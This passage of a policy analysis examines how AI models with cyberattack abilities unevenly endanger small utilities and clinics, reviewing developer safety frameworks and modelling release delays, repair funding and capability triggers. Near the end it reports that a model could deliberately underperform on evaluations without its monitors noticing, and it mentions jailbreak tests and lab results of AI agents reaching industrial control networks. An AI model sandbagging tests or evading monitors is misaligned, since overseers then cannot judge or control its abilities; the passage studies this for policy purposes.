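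The case for liability would also be stronger against contractors than against AI developers. The FBI and EPA found similar network setups, provided by third parties, at several victims, and warned that attackers could repeat their success wherever a contractor had installed the same vulnerable design. If a contractor gave 40 utilities the same unprotected modem, it could correct the design once and would know where to find all 40, so it could probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Holding a utility liable would make little sense if nobody had told it about the modem, but more sense if it had ignored repeated warnings.

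A government is well placed to help because it can search the whole country for exposed controllers at a low cost per utility. CISA already scans internet addresses for free for organizations that sign up, but a utility may list only the addresses it knows about, and a forgotten modem often uses one that belongs to a phone company. A national search could cover those addresses too, and phone companies could pass warnings on to their customers. Someone would still have to secure each device, and federal grants for water utilities have so far been too small to pay for that everywhere.

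Governments can also require utilities to check their security. In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, partly over the cost to small towns, and the agency withdrew the rule that October. A utility in Arkansas was among those attacked in July. Gus Serino, a control systems consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the rule would have removed most of the easy targets at fairly modest cost.

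Indiana, Maryland and New York, which have recent laws requiring security assessments of water systems, had no known victims. This is weak evidence that the laws worked, because attackers hitting 12 of the 50 states at random would have had a 43% chance of missing all three.

A legal duty does not guarantee good security either. Federal law requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, but exempts smaller ones. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) cites a 2024 EPA notice that more than 70% of the systems the agency had recently inspected were violating basic parts of this law. Large systems have more money than small ones, but they can also miss an exposed device. In 2024, the EPA's inspector general found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of 1,062 large systems, and those 97 served about 26.6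 million people.

### Protection that requires little local work

Organizations without security staff do best with protection that someone else keeps up to date, such as software that updates automatically. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (2009), Duebendorfer and Frei measured how quickly people moved to new versions of four browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome's active users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself without asking the user. The browsers differed in other ways, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

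Automatic updates are riskier for a hospital scanner or a water pump, because a restart at the wrong moment could hurt someone. A bad update can also stop thousands of organizations at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Manufacturers can reduce that risk by sending an update to a few customers first. For an office computer in a small clinic, never updating is probably more dangerous than updating automatically.

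Cloud hosting moves the work of patching to a provider. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at hundreds of organizations that ran it on their own servers. Microsoft had released a patch on July 8, but attackers found a way around it, and customers had to install another one about two weeks later. The flaws did not affect the version that Microsoft hosts, so a school using that version had nothing to install.

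A cloud provider cannot protect a customer whose password a criminal already has. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter customer accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data storage company. The accounts they entered did not have two-factor login turned on. Snowflake notified about 165 organizations that they might be affected. Moving to the cloud also makes more organizations depend on the same company, so a failure there can harm many of them, as happened when Change Healthcare went offline.

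Safer default settings can prevent some of these break-ins. Since 2019, Microsoft has turned on a basic set of protections, including two-factor login, for new business customers. In 2022 it reported that organizations using these defaults had 80% fewer compromises than its customers overall. Microsoft was judging its own product, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the defaults reached many firms that would never have hired anyone to choose the settings.

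Industrial equipment is catching up slowly. After the Aliquippa attack, Unitronics released software that required users to replace the default password, but it protected only devices that somebody updated. Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024, but only on consumer products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings on most new products with digital parts from December 2027, but a controller installed in 2010 will keep its settings until someone changes them.

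Managed providers can reach equipment that is already installed. In Saint-Noël, a small community in Quebec, attackers got into the drinking water system at about 7:30 a.m. on July 23, 2026. The town's only operator noticed shortly after 8:00. The shared network, which the regional authority runs for all the municipalities in the area, had not prevented the break-in, but the authority helped the operator restore normal service. LevelBlue reports no effect on water quality or supply. In the United States, Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official who helps lead DEF CON Franklin, plans to support small utilities through the managed providers they already use, according to McLaughlin.

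A provider's mistakes can also spread to all its customers. In 2021, criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya software that managed providers use to run their customers' computers, and spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses. The similar setups at several of July's victims carried the same risk on a smaller scale. A town that relies on a contractor can limit the damage by keeping its own copy of each controller's program, as WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* recommends. Without those copies, if an attack hits dozens of the contractor's customers, the town may have to wait for the contractor's help before it can restart a pump.

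## How a release decision could count uneven exposure

When a developer releases a model that can carry out cyberattacks, a company that patches its software in two weeks may face little danger, while a town that needs half a year may face a lot. The developer could estimate this difference in advance by working out which organizations would still have known weaknesses on release day and how long they would need to fix them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published frameworks for managing their models' most serious risks, but the release tests in those frameworks do not require this estimate.

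### What the developers' frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets." It reaches the Critical threshold if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have them during development.

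OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each attack cost $1.5 million, the average loss McGlave and colleagues estimated for an American hospital, $200 billion of damage would take more than 130,000 attacks. OpenAI deliberately chose a high bar and says its other safety work covers many smaller harms. One of its reasons for the High threshold is a growing volume of ordinary attacks, which would include a wave of ransomware against small firms. But the release decision depends on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI does not have to consider how quickly the likely victims could patch.

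GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on August 7 that the model might qualify. OpenAI released it on September 3. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections against criminal use and unauthorized actions by the model. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI did not discuss who would be exposed if these protections failed. It has promised to revise its framework, but the changes it described in August concern monitoring, alignment and the security of its own research systems.

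Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. Anthropic has held models back over cyber risk anyway. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The report could discuss uneven exposure, but the policy focuses on catastrophes such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, so attacks on a few thousand clinics would probably not count.

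Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one threshold for cyber risk, which a model reaches when it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale." For some other risks, including biological weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of ability that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Damage to many small organizations would fit best at this lower level, but Google has not yet set one for cyber. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, what rival models can do, and how often similar incidents have happened.

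Google's framework does not recommend the strongest protection against theft for a model at the cyber threshold, partly on the assumption that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" will limit the damage if someone steals the model. That assumption is reasonable for a large bank, but not for a clinic with nobody to run automated defenses.

The companies have other documents too, so the ones discussed above may not show all the ways they consider victims. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offense, and Anthropic covers its duties under California law in a separate framework. Anthropic also considered victims when it chose Glasswing partners partly by how many people an attack on them could affect. But a partner's reach is a poor guide to how fast the organizations that depend on it can install a patch.

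### A head-start calculation

A simple model can include the speed of repair. For each group of organizations, multiply the number that have not yet patched by the weekly chance of a successful attack and by the number of weeks they stay exposed, then add up the groups:

Expected victims = sum over groups of (unpatched organizations × weekly attack chance × weeks)

In an invented example, 1,000 fast firms patch at a steady rate over two weeks, and 50,000 slow firms do the same over 26 weeks. Once attackers have the model, each unpatched firm has a 0.1% chance per week of becoming a victim. If defenders get no head start, an average of 25,000 slow firms are unpatched over the 26 weeks, which gives 25,000 × 0.001 × 26 = 650 victims. The fast firms add one. If defenders get a 13-week head start, half of the slow firms have patched before the attacks begin. An average of 12,500 are then exposed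 over the remaining 13 weeks, which gives about 163 victims.

| Plan | Fast firms attacked | Slow firms attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 1 | 650 | 651 |
| 1-week head start | Fewer than 1 | 601 | 601 |
| 13-week head start | 0 | 163 | 163 |
| No head start, but help that halves the slow firms' patching time | 1 | 325 | 326 |
| 13-week head start with the same help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

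A head start half as long as the slow firms' patching time prevents three-quarters of the attacks, because half as many firms are exposed for half as long. The first week of head start prevents about 50 attacks, the 13th about 26 and the 26th only one. Everyone the 13-week head start fails to protect is in the slow group, so an average over all firms would hide where the remaining harm falls.

Combining help with a head start works better than either alone. In the example, help reduces the slow firms' patching time to 13 weeks, so they finish just as the attacks begin.

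If 10,000 of the slow firms never patch, about ten of them become victims each week once attackers have the model, for as long as criminals keep using the flaws. A delay postpones these attacks but does not lower the weekly number. With a 13-week head start, about 520 firms would become victims in the first year after the patches came out, including 390 that never patch.

For comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations before its general customers, who were to get it "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the example, a one-week head start would prevent fewer than 8% of the attacks. But the head start lasts until attackers can use the model's abilities, which may be much later than the public release if the safeguards work. In that case, it ends when someone defeats the safeguards or releases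 a comparable model without them.

### Assumptions that would change the answer

The most important assumption is that slow firms patch as quickly during a quiet head start as they would under attack. If they start patching only when the attacks begin, a 13-week delay still leads to 650 victims, just 13 weeks later, and it keeps the model from defenders who could have used it. The water utilities that left their controllers exposed for 110 days after a federal warning are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

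The model also assumes that patches exist when the head start begins, so a delay helps only if software makers get early access, or at least if defenders already know about enough flaws.

Attackers may not behave as the model assumes either. With a constant chance of attack per exposed firm, attacks fall as fewer firms are exposed. But if gangs have time for 25 successful attacks a week and can always find 25 exposed firms, a 13-week head start reduces the total from 650 to 325, not to 163. Attackers with weaker AI models could also study each patch and exploit the flaw it fixes during the head start, so the delay would prevent fewer attacks than the table shows.

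Finally, the calculation counts organizations, but a fast firm may be a software company that millions of people depend on. Suppose an attack on a fast firm affects 100 million people and an attack on a slow one affects 3,000. With no head start, the one expected victim among the fast firms would account for 100 million people affected, and all 650 slow firms for about two million. A developer that counts people affected would therefore protect the fast firms first, as Anthropic largely did. Counting deaths or bankruptcies could change the order.

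### Total harm, the worst-off and consent

The calculation so far makes waiting look better than it is, because it leaves out the organizations that a delayed model would have protected. Suppose well-defended firms outside the early-access program would use the model to stop 40 attacks a week of a kind that criminals already carry out. Each week of waiting then lets those 40 attacks succeed. The last column in the table counts each attack on a slow firm as two.

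| Plan | Attacks that use the new model | Attacks the model would have stopped | Total | Total with slow firms counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 651 | 0 | 651 | 1,301 |
| Wait 13 weeks | 163 | 520 | 683 | 845 |
| Wait 26 weeks | 0 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 |

Someone who wants as few victims as possible, whoever they are, would release now and rank the 26-week delay last. Anthropic's policy comes closest to this view, since the company aims for its models' benefits to exceed their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large." The main argument for this view is that the same loss hurts a victim at a well-run firm as much as any other victim. But losses often differ, because a large firm can borrow until it recovers, while a small one may close.

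Part of this objection is about measurement, and a developer could meet it by counting bankruptcies and deaths instead of attacks. The philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View offers another reason to favor the slow group. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so even an equal loss counts for more if it falls on people who already have less. If harm to slow firms counts double, waiting 13 weeks is best and releasing now is worst. However, nobody can derive that factor of two from the theory. Some slow firms are also profitable companies that chose not to spend money on security, so the extra weight should depend on the people who would suffer, not on how slowly a firm patches.

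A third view is that a developer may not expose people to a serious new risk that they have not accepted, even if others would gain more. Under this view, the 26-week delay is best, followed by the 13-week delay and then immediate release. Firms that wait for the model also suffer attacks, but those attacks would have happened even if nobody had built the model. Many people consider failing to prevent such attacks less wrong than making new ones possible. A critic can answer that this distinction means little to a firm that was attacked because the developer withheld a working defense.

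It is also hard to say who has accepted the risk. A company that ignores a free patch has arguably accepted some of it, but its customers have not, and neither has a utility that doesn't know about its own modem. If 10,000 firms never patch, a strict ban on imposing risk would block the release forever. A more workable rule would limit the added risk to any one organization. Without a delay, the average slow firm in the example has a 1.3% chance of becoming a victim, and a 13-week delay reduces that to about 0.3%. A firm that never patches has about a 5% chance in a year. A limit of 1% would therefore permit release after 13 weeks only if the developer or a government found another way to protect the firms that never patch.

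The three views are closer than they appear in the table if the developer can choose any release date. Waiting about five weeks results in the fewest total victims, about 624. The best delay becomes about 16 weeks if slow firms are counted twice, or if everyone is counted equally but the estimate of prevented attacks is lowered from 40 a week to 20. People who disagree about a release may therefore share the same values but disagree about how much the model would help defenders, a question that tests and surveys could help settle.

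### Waiting until enough systems are repaired

A developer could replace a fixed delay with a condition, such as releasing the model only when 80% of the slow group has patched. In the example, that would take about 21 weeks and leave about 26 victims. Help that halves the patching time would shorten the wait to about ten weeks, which would give a developer that wants to release sooner a reason to pay for that help.

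Several organizations could measure the share. Software makers often know which versions their customers run, and device manufacturers may know which products have checked for updates. Governments can scan the internet for exposed systems, as CISA already does for organizations that sign up. Each method misses some systems, so an independent auditor would need to combine them and check a random sample in person. Anthropic's public count of patches does not cover whether they have been installed. The company said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and deploying patched software.

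A developer could manipulate the result by choosing which systems to count. If it measured all 51,000 firms together, it could reach 80% while 10,000 slow firms remained unprotected. The condition would have to apply to each group separately and cover hidden devices as well as those that respond to a scan. It would also have to require another protection for equipment that cannot be patched, such as moving it off the open internet.

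The larger problem is that a single developer can't make others wait. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, and Google considers rival models when it decides whether a release adds risk. These clauses make sense, because a rival's release can end the head start for everyone. But under them, a developer would probably drop a condition on repairs as soon as one competitor ignored it. A government could apply the condition to every developer in its jurisdiction. In May, according to HSToday, the Trump administration proposed mandatory vetting of models before release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Such a system could include a repair condition, although it would not bind foreign developers.

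### Paying for repairs before release

A developer could instead commit to funding repairs for named groups, such as rural hospitals and water systems with fewer than 10,000 customers. Because the developer controls its own spending, this condition is easier to meet than one that depends on what thousands of strangers do. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Most of the organizations below the security poverty line would need someone to use the tools for them.

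Spending is easy to inflate, even though an accountant can check it. A developer can count its own credits at full price and announce a large sum, when providing them costs it much less. It can also choose groups that were about to become customers, or count an organization as helped when somebody there creates an account. The commitment should therefore specify the work, such as closing every known remote connection that lacks a password at 2,000 water systems, and someone independent of the developer should test a sample afterward. State water regulators or the traveling technicians who already visit small utilities could do the testing if somebody paid them.

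Funding without a delay would leave 326 victims in the example, twice as many as a 13-week delay without funding. But a technician can reach some of the firms that never patch, for which a delay does nothing. The benefits of funding last longer too, because a controller that is no longer on the open internet is also safer from the next model.

### A capability trigger

In May, David Mussington proposed tying the deployment of defenses to what models can do. Defenses would be deployed once models could complete four of the seven steps in an attack on an industrial control system. At the time, models completed an average of 1.3 steps.

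Newer tests suggest that models have improved a great deal since then. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October on tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case they got from a compromised outer network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen used its own scenarios, so its results don't convert to a score out of seven, and a laboratory may be easier to attack than a working plant. Still, models that can move physical equipment in an unfamiliar system have probably passed the point at which Mussington wanted governments to act. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) had reported in September that Claude could help plan attacks on controllers that water utilities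 use. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) described operators as running out of time.

An average number of steps can also be misleading. A model that completes all seven steps of an attack in half its attempts and none in the rest averages 3.5, which is below the trigger. A better trigger would also count completed attacks.

The British AI Security Institute or its American counterpart could run the tests, since both already test models with their safeguards off. They would have to decide how much help to give the model. Mussington wanted developers to disclose which harnesses they had tested. A developer that tested its model without a good harness could stay below the trigger and still release a dangerous product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would be a natural place to agree on common rules for such tests, since its *Managing Advanced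 Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the first report in its series to address a single type of risk.

Models can distort the results too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities on its own, but a dishonest developer could push a model to do the same. Scores can also be too high if the test material was in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on one public exploit benchmark, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recent flaws.

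Even an honestly run test may give little warning. On the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success in one generation. A trigger set anywhere between those two results would have gone off only once the more capable model existed. If technicians need a year to reach most small water systems, governments have to send them while models are still failing the test.
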